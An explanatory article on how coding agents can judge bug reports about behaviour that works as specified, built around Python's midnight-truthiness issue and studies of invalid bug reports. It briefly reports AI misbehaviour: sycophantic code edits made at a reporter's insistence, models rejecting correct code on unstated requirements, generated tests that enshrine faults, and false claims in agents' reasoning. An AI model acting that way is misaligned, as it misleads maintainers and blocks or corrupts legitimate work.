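# How coding agents should handle bug reports about behaviour that matches the specification

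## What it means for code to meet its specification and still be called wrong

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository, runs commands and edits code with little supervision. Much of its work comes from issue trackers, where users report problems with software and developers discuss them. Some of these reports, called works-as-designed reports, describe behaviour that the developers intended and that matches the specification but not the reporter's expectation. "Specification" here means any statement the project treats as defining what its code must do, including documentation, standards, tests and recorded design decisions. Works-as-designed reports are common enough that trackers have standing labels for closing them. They are awkward for an agent because the reporter and the developers can both be right.

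### Midnight in Python

Python lets a programmer put any value after `if`. Zero, the empty string, empty collections and `None`, the marker for a missing value, count as false, and nearly everything else counts as true. Before version 3.5, the standard library's time-of-day object broke this pattern by counting as false only at midnight.

Wecker (2012) reported to Python's tracker on 3 February 2012, in issue 13936, that Python treated midnight as false. Wecker's program filled in a default with the lines `if not start_time: start_time = default_time`, which overwrote a start time of midnight.

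The developers who answered did not know at first whether the behaviour was intentional. Georg Brandl reasoned that it must be, because time objects would always be true unless someone had written a method to change that. Alexander Belopolsky remembered a discussion. Then Tim Peters found the passage in the documentation defining a time as true if and only if its value in minutes, minus its offset from UTC, is not zero. Wecker had looked for such a passage on that page and missed it. By then Wecker had switched to testing `if start_time is None`, which worked, and apologised for the noise. Peters closed the report as "invalid" 45 minutes after it arrived.

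In November 2012 Danilo Bargen asked the developers to reopen the bug report. He had built a form for opening hours in Django, a Python web framework, that required an opening time and a closing time together. The form rejected a business that opened at 12:00 and closed at 00:00. A page template that printed a dash for missing times also printed one for midnight. According to Edge (2014) in LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 13, 2014*, nothing came of the request for over a year.

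Shai Berger, a Django committer, ran into the same behaviour in March 2014. Belopolsky replied that every developer who had commented agreed the report was invalid, and sent Berger to python-ideas, a mailing list for proposed changes to the language. There Berger (2014) argued, in *Please reconsider the Boolean evaluation of midnight*, that people who write `if var` about a time nearly always mean "if there is a time", and that nobody wants special behaviour at midnight. Berger also objected on principle that midnight is an ordinary value with nothing zero-like about it, and saw no reason for Python's smallest time to count as false when its smallest date, 1 January of the year 1, counts as true.

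Alyssa Coghlan, a core developer, reopened the issue the same day but changed its type in the tracker from "behavior" to "enhancement", acknowledging that the software had been working as specified.

The discussion then showed that "midnight is false" was an inaccurate summary of the rule, which subtracts the UTC offset from the clock time, in minutes, and treats zero as false. In Brisbane, ten hours ahead of UTC, 10:00 gives 600 − 600 = 0 and counts as false. Five hours behind UTC, 19:00 is the same time in UTC, but it gives 1140 − (−300) = 1440 and counts as true. Donald Stufft pointed out that no time with a negative offset can be false, because the clock would have to show a negative number of minutes, and Coghlan called this incoherent.

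The other side also had a case, since the module did exactly what its documentation described. Its designers had wanted to leave room for clock arithmetic, in which midnight would be a real zero, although nobody had since added it. Belopolsky had code that used the behaviour to count events at midnight towards the previous day. Mark Lawrence saw no reason to change something that had worked as documented for perhaps nine years because some people had not read the documentation.

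Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, had the most influence in the matter. On the same thread, he wrote that a time would never be false if he were designing the module again, and that the only remaining question was how safe a change would be (van Rossum, 2014). He suggested searching for programs that relied on the behaviour, of which he expected very few, and for programs it had broken, of which he expected plenty. Eleven days later, he reported that a friend at SourceGraph had searched a limited body of code and found that only Python's own unit test relied on it (Rodrigues, Turnbull and van Rossum, 2014).

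Two days later, on 20 March 2014, Benjamin Peterson removed the behaviour without a warning release first. Coghlan had proposed one, but van Rossum doubted that a warning could work here. In the release notes for Python 3.5, the developers described the old behaviour as "obscure and error-prone".

### Verification and validation

Much of the argument was about the word "bug". Chris Angelico wrote that a bug is behaviour that differs from the documentation or the intent, so midnight's behaviour was only a "wart". Berger replied that the semantics of English were not the point.

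Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the program serves the need it was built for. In 1984 Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" (reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*). The midnight behaviour passed verification easily, as Peters showed with one quotation from the manual. Nobody in the 2012 thread attempted validation, and they had little reason to, because the only reporter already had a working program.

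The word "requirement" causes similar trouble. *Requirements Iceberg* (Berry, 2004) quotes an IEEE definition that covers both a capability a user needs and a capability a system must have to satisfy a specification. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether midnight met the requirement. It is clearer to use "requirement" only for what the people concerned need to be true in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down.

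Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how needs and specifications fit together in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They separate the machine, meaning the computer system that developers build, from the environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* glosses as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Zave's summary says that only the environment matters for requirements. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment. He defines a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that lets an implementer build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment, so an implementer can satisfy a specification perfectly without knowing what it is for.

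The relation between the pieces is short enough to write in symbols:

D, S ⊢ R

D is domain knowledge, which is what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the software. S is the specification and R is the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. The formula means that, given how the world works, a machine that behaves as specified will bring about what people need.

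Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, illustrates this with a locked door. The requirement is that only authorised people get into a building. A computer cannot tell who is authorised, but it can check a password, so the specification is that the door unlocks when someone types a valid one. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if the domain knowledge behind it is correct, namely that authorised people have passwords, remember them and keep them to themselves. That may be true in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same program can let unauthorised people in while still meeting its specification.

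Easterbrook adds a step below this one, written in the same notation as P, C ⊢ S, meaning that the program P, running on the computer C, satisfies the specification S. If both steps hold, the program meets the requirement. Bug fixing usually means repairing P so that P, C ⊢ S holds. In a works-as-designed report, that step already holds, so the fault, if there is one, is above it.

Code can meet its specification and still be wrong for two reasons. The developers may have reasoned badly, so that the requirement R does not follow from the specification even with the domain knowledge they wrote down. Or R may follow, but the domain knowledge is false. Easterbrook counts the first as a failure of verification and the second as a failure of validation. The vocabulary is not settled, since Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the whole relation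 the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". Distinguishing bad reasoning from false domain knowledge is more useful than either label.

Now take midnight:

- R: if a user supplies a time, the program treats it as supplied.
- S: a time is false exactly when its minutes minus its UTC offset come to zero, with no seconds left over.
- D: Python programmers use `None` for a missing time and check for it by writing `if t:`. Users sometimes enter midnight.

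Suppose a user enters 00:00 with no time zone. Under the specification S, this value is false. Under the domain assumptions D, the program tests the value with `if t:` and so treats the time as missing. The requirement R was that the program treat it as present. For this input, S and D together therefore entail the opposite of R, even if every line of the interpreter is correct.

Defenders of the old behaviour were in effect assuming a different D. Skip Montanaro held that the mistake lay in application code that used `None` as a marker but did not test for it explicitly. If programmers always wrote `if t is not None:`, the truth value of midnight would not matter, and R would hold whatever S was. Much of the dispute was therefore about what Python programmers type, which is a factual question. Van Rossum's proposed search was a better way to answer it than further debate about whether midnight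 resembles zero.

Reading code is a poor way for an agent to answer that sort of question, because the repository contains P and usually a good deal of S, but D depends largely on what users do elsewhere. According to *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, validating requirements depends heavily on this kind of knowledge.

### Four places the fault can lie

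When a user complains and the developers reply that the software is working, the fault may be in the code, the specification, the documentation or the reporter's expectation. Each needs a very different fix, so it helps to find out where the fault is before editing anything.

Code is at fault when it departs from the specification. Anyone can confirm the fault by running an input that a written rule covers and seeing that the output breaks the rule. Suppose Python had treated the time 00:30 as false. The documented formula gives 30 for that time, and a nonzero result means true, so nobody would have needed to discuss the design. In such cases, a developer corrects the code, adds a test and leaves the specification alone.

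A faulty specification is harder to demonstrate because the code, manual and tests all agree, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. By March 2014, four people had independently reported trouble with Python treating midnight as false. Python's date and datetime objects were always true. Time objects didn't support arithmetic and couldn't be converted to numbers, so programmers had no reason to expect one to act as zero. Edge found only two people, Peters and Belopolsky, who said they had used the behaviour, and neither had distributed those programs widely. This is a fairly strong case that the specification was wrong, though the search for users was small.

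The remedy is to change the specification, which requires someone with the authority to do so, and then to update everything that repeats it. Peterson's commit, CPython's *remove the ability of datetime.time to be considered false*, changes six files: two implementations of the module, its reference manual, its tests, the changelog and the advice for people moving to version 3.5. An agent that only deleted the method responsible would have left the manual wrong and the tests failing. Montanaro preferred a milder change that kept midnight false and corrected the odd time-zone cases. That would also have required a new specification, because the code correctly computed the documented formula.

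Documentation is at fault when the behaviour is sound but the description is missing, wrong or hard to find. The passage on midnight had some of these faults. Wecker looked for it and missed it. It is also unclear about seconds, since "converting it to minutes" could mean dropping them, whereas the code treated 00:00:01 as true. Belopolsky first responded by inviting better wording, which is the right remedy if users who read that wording would be content with the behaviour.

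Ewing (2014), believing that Python's treatment of midnight as false was undocumented, warned on python-ideas that documenting it would only enshrine a bad decision. Ewing then learned that the manual had covered it all along, but kept the same opinion. Coghlan, in a message quoted by Edge, cited a saying from usability work: "You can't document your way out of a usability problem". People do not think to look up whether an object has a zero when everything else about it suggests that it is not a number.

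Documentation usually describes the specification and is also part of it. When the manual and the code disagree, either may be wrong. Only evidence of what the developers intended, such as a design record or a test with a comment, can settle which.

The remaining possibility is that the reporter's expectation is at fault. This is the case when the software does what its users need, the documentation is clear enough, and the reporter has misread something or wanted something the project does not offer. It is good evidence for this if a convenient alternative already exists, or if an explanation satisfies the reporter. The remedy is to explain the behaviour and leave the code unchanged. On the evening of 3 February 2012, Wecker's report fitted this description fairly well, and closing it was reasonable given the evidence the developers had. Two years later the behaviour was the same, but the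 evidence had changed, and the best diagnosis was that the specification was at fault.

### Why passing tests do not settle it

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is correct. The oracle problem is that a lot of software has no independent oracle, so testers fall back on the specification or on what the program already does.

Python's test suite contained assertions that midnight was false. An agent that ran the suite in 2012 would have seen it pass, and could have concluded only that the code matched the specification, which nobody disputed. If the agent had made midnight true, the tests would have failed, but only because the code no longer matched the specification. Peterson had to reverse four assertions in the commit that changed the behaviour. The unit test that van Rossum's friend found in a search existed because the behaviour did, so it wasn't evidence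 that anyone needed the behaviour.

The reporter's complaint is also an oracle, but a weak one, because people's expectations differ. Comparing the behaviour with related features is sometimes better. Late in the thread, for example, Justin Brown showed that the earliest possible date counted as true, with or without a time.

### What an agent can do with such a report

Trackers record the outcome of a report in a closing label, which is less informative than it appears. "Works as designed" means that the behaviour is intended. "Wontfix" means that the maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes to a project and its specification, will not act, whether or not they sympathise. "Invalid" is the loosest label and, in the broad sense, covers any report that maintainers close as needing no code change, including duplicates and misfiled questions. Issue 13936 was labelled "not a bug"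 for 25 months and has been labelled "fixed" since then.

SWE-bench, an influential 2023 benchmark for coding agents, gives a model a real GitHub issue and the repository, then runs the project's tests on the model's patch. Every task comes from an issue that ended in an accepted code change, so leaving the code alone is never the right answer there.

Outside the benchmark, an agent can respond in four ways. One is to ask a person a clarifying question about something the repository does not settle. In the midnight case, the useful question for the maintainers and other users was whether anyone depended on the behaviour.

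A coding agent can infer what the reporter needs. Wecker's need was clear enough from two lines of code, because a programmer who writes `if not start_time` and then assigns a default wants the default only when there is no start time.

The agent can change code, but it matters a great deal whose repository it is working in. Wecker was free to change one condition in Wecker's own program, whereas changing Python itself meant a new specification and a risk to other people's programs. An agent that edits the library because a complaint has arrived shows action bias, the tendency to edit code when no edit is warranted. If it edits because the reporter insists, against the evidence, that is sycophancy.

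The agent can also decline to change the code and explain why. Ending a task without changing executable code is called abstention. An agent that abstains can still improve the documentation or pass the complaint to someone who can reconsider the design. Peters declined in 2012 by quoting the manual, and Belopolsky declined in 2014 by telling Berger where to take the argument.

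## How often users report intended behaviour as a bug

A coding agent that receives a bug report needs some idea of how likely it is that the software is behaving as intended. Published figures differ by a factor of ten. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (Gön, Dinç and colleagues, 2026) gives counts from the Brave web browser's tracker, which imply that about 2% of all closed reports were works-as-designed. *ISSUELIGHTER* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 19% of reports in three Python projects to a user's misunderstanding. Some of that difference is real, but a lot of it comes from what the researchers counted.

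### Bug reports that are not about bugs

The early counts came from research on defect prediction, in which a program learns from a project's history which files are likely to contain bugs. The training data must identify which past changes fixed bugs, and researchers usually relied on each issue's type in the tracker for this.

In 2013 Herzig, Just and Zeller checked by hand whether 7,401 reports from five projects had been filed under the right type, according to *On the Feasibility of Automated Prediction of Bug and Non-Bug Issues* (Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch, 2020). They sorted each report by what it described: a bug, an improvement, a new feature, a refactoring (a change to the code's structure that leaves its behaviour alone), documentation, or something else. Gön and colleagues say that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs belonged in another category. As a result, 39% of the files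 marked as defective in the data had never contained a bug.

Part of this came from the Bugzilla tracker's default setting rather than from what users believed. Bugzilla set new reports to "bug", and reporters didn't change it.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, repeated the exercise on 38 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. Two researchers independently read all 11,295 issues that had the type "bug" and a link to a code change, and three researchers settled the disagreements together. In the median project, 42.3% of these issues were not bugs, and even in the best project about a fifth were mislabelled. Most of the mislabelled issues were improvements, and the rest concerned documentation, tests and other matters. Only 1.3% of a sample of 1,833 issues with other types turned out to be bugs.

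The 42.3% figure is not the share of users who complain about intended behaviour, because Herbold and colleagues looked only at issues that developers had closed as fixed at least once. Their data leaves out any report that a developer closed by quoting the manual, as Peters did with Wecker's in 2012. It can include reports of intended behaviour that developers later agreed to change, as with midnight in 2014, unless someone corrected the issue's type, as Coghlan did.

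### Why "not a bug" is wider than "works as designed"

Maintainers can have many reasons for closing a report without changing code. Gön and colleagues combined five earlier taxonomies of invalid reports into seven causes:

- a fault in an external system or dependency
- a wrong setting on the user's machine
- a feature request
- a failure that nobody can reproduce
- a question
- software working as designed
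- a bug that a newer version has already fixed

Working as designed is the only cause that all five taxonomies include, under names ranging from "Misunderstanding on Functionality" to "Does Not Comply with User Expectations". Duplicates are left off the list because a duplicate report can still describe a real bug.

In most of these cases, nobody disagrees about the design. One Brave user reported that the browser's icon had disappeared from notifications after a macOS update. The user was right that something had broken, but the fault was in Chromium, which Brave is built on. A user who reports a bug that has already been fixed is also right that the bug existed.

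Works-as-designed reports are much harder to distinguish from feature requests. Someone who objects to intended behaviour is usually also asking for different behaviour, and whether this reads as a complaint or a request can depend on how politely they phrase it.

The wider category can be misleading, as a Turkish bank's tracker shows. *Issue Report Validation in an Industrial Context* (Aktas, Cakmak and colleagues, 2023) studied Softtech, which builds software for IsBank. In 2022 Softtech received 111,534 reports and returned 28,775 of them (25.8%) to the bank's help desk without resolving them as software problems. Returning a report took almost as long as completing one (3.46 days on average, against 3.91), and staff reassigned the returned reports about twice as often.

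But few of these reports seem to have been about design. Aktas and colleagues labelled 1,200 reports from October 2020 by hand and classed 159 (13.25%) as "non-issues". In 93% of those, someone was asking the software team to do a task for them, such as archiving a loan application. The researchers suggest the clerks may have lacked a screen for the task or not known how to use it.

### Brave

Gön and colleagues chose Brave because it is popular and its maintainers label invalid reports carefully. In January 2026 they collected all 38,789 closed reports, of which 8,289 (21%) had at least one label that the project uses for invalid reports. The most common of these labels was "duplicate", with 2,285 reports. The label "wontfix", which in this project means the behaviour is intended, had 925.

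The researchers read a sample of the reports to find the actual causes. They first removed duplicates, stale reports, reports that developers had resolved without recording a release, and requests that belonged with the support team, which left 4,463 reports. They dropped those from before 2022, which left 1,404, and drew 302 at random. Two of the three annotators read each report, and the third decided when they disagreed.

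They classed 48 of the 302 reports (16%) as working as designed. Given the sample size, the true share among the 1,404 could be from about 12% to 20%. Another 41 were feature requests, and 35 described failures that nobody could reproduce. Surprisingly, 60 (20%) described real defects that called for a code change, even though all 302 had been labelled invalid.

The annotators often disagreed about the cause. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.57, on a scale where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. Gön and colleagues conclude that some of these reports are ambiguous even to people who have read the whole discussion. A difference of a few reports between two causes is therefore very weak evidence that one is more common.

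In one of their examples, a user complained that the browser kept restarting after updates and had lost all the user's tabs. A maintainer answered that this was expected because updates take effect only after a restart. That explains the restart but not the lost tabs, which may have been what bothered the user. An annotator could reasonably class the report as working as designed or as a sign that the design fails to meet a need.

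The 2% figure for Brave is a rough calculation from these numbers. If 16% of all 4,463 reports described behaviour that was working as designed, that would be about 710 reports, or 1.8% of everything closed. Counting the "wontfix" labels instead gives 2.4%. Both figures are probably lower than the share among users' reports, because the total includes tasks that Brave's developers filed for themselves.

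### pandas, scikit-learn and mypy

Ran and colleagues focused on reports from outside the project teams. They used three Python projects: pandas for data analysis, scikit-learn for machine learning, and mypy, which checks programs for type errors without running them. They collected reports opened since 8 August 2025 and closed by 8 March 2026. Then they removed duplicates, reports by maintainers and scripts, and reports with neither a comment nor a linked code change.

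Of the 520 remaining reports, 257 (49%) were invalid. A report counted as valid if the maintainers had acknowledged its main claim. Two annotators agreed well on this (kappa 0.85), but it is easier to judge than why a report was invalid, which Brave's annotators had to decide.

The researchers then sorted the 257 invalid reports into 13 causes. The most common was "user misunderstanding", with 97 reports, or 38% of the invalid ones and 19% of all 520. The next most common, failures that nobody could reproduce, had 26.

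The "user misunderstanding" category is slightly wider than "works as designed". It also includes reports from people who misread correct documentation or misunderstood how the project runs its automatic tests, so somewhat fewer than 97 of its reports are about intended behaviour.

The projects also differed a lot. Misunderstandings accounted for 12% of the reports to pandas, 13% to scikit-learn and 29% to mypy, so a single rate for Python projects would be a poor guide to any of the three. Mypy's rate may be higher because its main output is error messages about users' code. Users who think a message is wrong have an obvious reason to file a bug, and they will sometimes be mistaken.

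### Issues labelled "wontfix"

Some projects use "wontfix" for intended behaviour, but two studies suggest that it is not a good way to find works-as-designed reports.

In *Won't We Fix this Issue?*, Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo (2019) read 667 "wontfix" issues from 97 projects written mostly in C#. More than half were requests for features that developers considered unnecessary or had already built. Another 143 (21.4%) reported problems that were not bugs, including duplicates and wrong settings. Only 63 (9.4%) were real bugs, which developers mostly left unfixed because a fix was too expensive or impossible, or the bug was not critical.

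Developers closed 33.5% of the issues opened as bug reports with the explanation that there was no bug. The median "not a bug" issue closed after 16 days, compared with 74 days for feature requests. People with a role in the project had opened 57% of the 667 issues, so these were not all complaints from confused users.

Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025), in *Deciphering WONTFIX*, searched 3,132 of GitHub's most popular repositories and found that 29.6% used the "wontfix" label. They read 400 of the 44,376 issues with that label and sorted them into eight reasons, none of which is "works as designed". The most common reason, at 25%, was that nobody discussed the issue, and another 7% of the issues were not in English. Some works-as-designed reports are probably among the issues that had a workaround (14%) or did not interest the maintainers (9%), but the published categories do not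 separate them.

In Brave's tracker, "wontfix" means that the behaviour is intended, but in other trackers it can mean that the bug is real but would take a lot of work to fix, or that nobody replied. An agent that finds the label on an old issue should read the discussion before citing the label as evidence of what the developers intended.

| Source | Size | Label | What it can show | What it cannot show |
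|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzig, Just and Zeller | 7,401 reports, five projects | Issue type | How often "bug" is the wrong type | How often users object to intended behaviour |
| Herbold and colleagues | 11,295 issues, 38 Apache projects | "Bug", with a linked code change | The same, across more projects | Anything about reports closed without a fix |
| Aktas and colleagues | 111,534 bank reports; 1,200 read by hand | "Returned"; "non-issue" | The cost of rejecting reports | Disputes about design |
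| Gön and colleagues | 38,789 closed Brave reports; 302 read by hand | Brave's labels for invalid reports | How mixed, and how often wrong, those labels are | Precise rates for each cause |
| Ran and colleagues | 520 reports, three Python projects | Valid or invalid, with 13 causes | How often outside reporters misunderstand | Decisions that maintainers reverse later |
| Panichella and colleagues | 667 issues, 97 C# projects | "Wontfix" | Why developers refuse | How common such refusals are among all reports |
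| Curtis and colleagues | 400 issues from popular repositories | "Wontfix" | How many projects use the label | The share that works as designed |

### Why the shares are hard to compare

A maintainer's label can be wrong. The 60 valid reports in Brave's sample are the clearest evidence of this, and the Python data has a smaller example. IssueLighter, the agent that Ran and colleagues built, found evidence against four closures. The researchers filed new reports with that evidence, and the maintainers accepted all four and merged fixes.

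The true number of maintainers' mistakes among the 520 cases is unknown and may be higher than four. The researchers defined a valid report as one whose claim the maintainers acknowledged, so their annotation could not have caught a maintainer's mistake. They found the four only because they investigated cases where their agent disagreed with the label.

Closed reports can also reopen. Ran and colleagues recorded the state of each report on 9 March 2026, when the oldest was seven months old. Researchers who took a similar snapshot of Python's tracker in 2013 would have classified Wecker's midnight report as a user misunderstanding, and that label would have remained in their dataset after Python's developers changed the behaviour. Snapshots of recent reports therefore probably overstate how often the user was simply wrong, although nobody has measured by how much.

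Sampling strongly affects these rates. Ran and colleagues excluded 132 reports by maintainers. Including them and counting them all as valid would have lowered the invalid share from 49% to 39%. Brave's total includes maintainers' reports, which is one reason its rate looks so low. Panichella and colleagues chose C# projects because they expected to find many "wontfix" issues there. Within one company, Aktas and colleagues found non-issues in a quarter of the reports about credit cards and in none of the 76 about consumer loans.

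Because of these differences, no published percentage is a good starting estimate for a new repository. The project's own closed reports are a better source if the agent reads some of the discussions instead of counting labels.

### Reports written with AI

Almost all of these studies assume that a person wrote each report after running into a problem, which is less and less often true. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports opened in 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share with signs of AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. This includes bugs that an AI system found, bugs that people found and AI helped diagnose or write up, and reports that maintainers only suspected of involving AI. The count misses AI use that left no trace, so the real share may well be higher.

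Whether AI has increased the total number of reports is less clear. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used weekly data from 294 repositories for 2023 and 2024 to predict what 2025 would have looked like without a surge in AI use. Pull requests (proposed code changes) were 6.8% above the prediction. Issues were 8.1% below it, the opposite of what the researchers expected, though they rose sharply towards the end of the year. The share of issues that developers completed was 3.4% below the prediction.

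The figures for issues are uncertain. As a check, Afroz and colleagues tested their model as if the surge had begun in January 2024, when it should have shown no effect. It still showed one for issues, which suggests that issue trackers were already changing for other reasons. The evidence for a surge is stronger for pull requests. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found at most five a month until the late summer of 2025 and more than 320 a month from May to July 2026. However, only 76 repositories had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total.

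AI-assisted bug reports have improved. Liu and colleagues found that, among AI-assisted reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter. The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is consistent with this. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws, and about one in six was genuine. AI-generated submissions pushed that below one in twenty, and curl ended the payments in January 2026. By April the rate was back to about one in six, and in October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality".

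Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (the scripts or steps meant to trigger a bug), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. Maintainers did slightly more work on reports where a person had found the bug and used AI to help report it than on comparable reports made without AI. They did less work on reports where an AI system had found the bug, which may mean that such reports are easier to settle or that maintainers pay less attention to them.

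Many maintainers would like to spend less time on submissions of this kind. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they were likely to tighten automatic checks, and 71% were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. Only 34% were likely to bring in more people to sort submissions. Tighter checks and unreviewed closures could make label noise worse. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers gave no reason for flagging or closing most of the pull requests they considered slop. If maintainers handle bug reports the same way, a larger share of the reports labelled "invalid" will be ones that nobody reviewed.

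AI also weakens some of the cues that readers use to judge a report. In the data from Liu and colleagues, reports with AI involvement tended to be more complete but were not necessarily more valid. Using AI to write the text had no association with validity, while using it to reproduce the bug was associated with 2.25 times the odds of a valid report. However, a working reproducer is good evidence only that the behaviour happens, not that it is unintended. Works-as-designed reports describe something the software really does, so they can be reproduced too, as Wecker's two lines reproduced the midnight problem every time.

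## Checking whether the code really does what was specified

Before an agent treats a complaint as a works-as-designed report, it has to check that the software behaves as the reporter describes and that somebody intended this. The maintainers usually haven't commented yet, and the reporter may have misread the software or the manual. The agent has to run the software first, because if the behaviour doesn't occur, there is no intention to look for. If it does occur, the agent has to find out what the project has stated about the behaviour and compare that with what the software did.

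### Reproducing the behaviour

The agent should first run the smallest program that shows the problem, using the version the reporter used. For midnight in Python, one line is enough, `print(bool(time(0, 0)))`. At this stage, printing the result is better than writing a test that asserts what it should be, since that is the point in dispute.

If the agent cannot reproduce the behaviour, the report may still be correct. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, studied two tools that use language models to write tests reproducing reported bugs. All the bugs in the benchmark were real, since developers had later fixed them, but with GPT-5-mini, a small model, the tools reproduced only 45.5% and 62.4% of them. Most of the 435 failures the researchers examined (some from runs with an older model) were mechanical or implementation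 errors. In one case the test runner rejected a command-line option, and in another a simulated input did not behave like the real one. *ReProAgent* (2026) reached 70.3% on the same benchmark with the same model.

These tests had to fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, which is harder than just showing the behaviour. Even so, a failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence that the report is wrong. The agent should check the version, platform and settings before rejecting the report.

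The next step is to try the latest version. If the behaviour is gone, the developers may have fixed a bug, but they may also have changed the design. An agent that tested whether midnight counts as true would get false on Python 3.4 and true on 3.5. It could wrongly conclude that 3.4 had not followed its specification, unless it read the release notes for 3.5.

Sometimes the behaviour appears only in the newer version. This may be a regression, meaning that a change broke something by accident, but most differences between versions are deliberate. *DiffTestGen* (2026) presents a tool that generates tests that give different results before and after a pull request. Among 70 pull requests where only this tool had found a difference, a classifier based on a language model judged seven to be regressions. The researchers checked those seven by hand and confirmed five. They did not check the other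 63, which may include more regressions.

### Finding out what the developers intended

Once the agent has seen the behaviour, it needs to find every statement of what the behaviour should be. The obvious places to look are the documentation, any standards the project follows, the tests, the commit history and earlier issues, all of which can be misleading.

Documentation is the best evidence of what a project has promised its users, but it can be wrong from the start. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose documentation wrongly said it was case-insensitive. Other methods in the same class were, so a developer had probably copied the text. The paper's tool generates and runs tests because just reading the code alongside its documentation can miss such errors.

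The documentation may also not cover the reported behaviour. *DocPrism* (2025) found that language models flag far too many functions when asked to find inconsistencies between code and documentation, often just because some detail is undocumented. If the manual does not mention an edge case, the omission is not evidence that the behaviour there is a bug or that it is intended.

An outside standard, such as the definition of a file format, is often stronger evidence because the project's developers did not derive it from their own code. The agent still has to find out which version of the standard the project follows and whether the maintainers have chosen to depart from it.

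A passing test doesn't prove that the code meets its specification, because the person who wrote the test may have run the code and copied down the result. Language models do this too. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured the risk in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* by inserting faults into 145 past pull requests from three scientific Python projects. They chose faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had a model write new tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the new tests asserted the faulty behaviour, so they would fail as soon as someone fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Of the tests that asserted a fault, 83% to 91% still asserted it after several more commits.

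The faults were artificial, and the experiment assumed a developer who accepts every generated test without checking it, so the rates in real projects may be lower. But an agent cannot tell from an assertion alone whether the behaviour it checks was intended, so it should look up the commit that added the test. A test added with a bug fix and a comment explaining the rule is good evidence of intent, while one from a large batch added to increase coverage is much weaker evidence.

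An agent that writes its own test to check the code against the specification can also mistake the code's actual behaviour for the expected behaviour. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that this made a model worse at recognising correct assertions when the code it was shown had a bug.

Commit history can show why a behaviour was introduced. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that reads a pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion, and judges whether a change in behaviour fits what the developers meant to do. An agent investigating a report can use similar evidence by tracing the behaviour back to the commit that introduced it. If the commit message describes the behaviour, somebody intended it at the time. If the message is about something else, the behaviour may be a side effect. The last commit to touch a line may only have reformatted it,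 so the agent sometimes has to look further back.

Earlier issues often contain the fullest explanations, but these can be out of date, as the 2012 discussion of midnight was two years later.

When nobody has documented the behaviour, the code can contain clues about whether it was deliberate. The extra method that made midnight false, for example, was good evidence that somebody had chosen that behaviour, though not that the choice was good.

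The repository often doesn't settle whether a behaviour is a bug. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from bugs that maintainers had confirmed by fixing them. They wanted only bugs whose correct behaviour a reader could infer from the repository alone, for example from its documentation, types, tests or the standards it refers to. They asked three models, three times each, whether a bug met this criterion, and kept it only if every answer was yes. This removed 40% of the candidates. A single no was enough to remove a bug, so the share that the repository leaves open is probably lower. But maintainers had treated the removed candidates as bugs too, so the absence of a written rule does not show that a behaviour is intended.

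### Why reading the code is not enough

Once the agent has the behaviour and the statements, it has to decide whether they agree. Models have been bad at judging this just by reading the code beside the requirement. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programming tasks with correct and faulty solutions and asked whether each solution met the requirement, without letting the models run anything.

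On one set of Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 26% to 36%. Across all models and problem sets, about 14% of the explanations for rejecting correct code relied on an unstated requirement, and another 12% misread a real one. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. Still, an agent handling a bug report is in a similar position to the models that had to propose a fix, since its user expects a patch.

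More recent models also make false statements about code while they work on it. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of harder software tasks. They extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the models' written reasoning in the 400 runs. A separate agent checked each claim against the original repository and the documentation of its libraries.

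The checking agent refuted 13.5% of the claims about what existing code does, compared with 5.5% of those about what the task required. Two researchers reviewed a sample of all the refuted claims and agreed with 86.3% of the refutations, so some of the 13.5% are false alarms, but nobody searched for false claims that the checking agent had missed.

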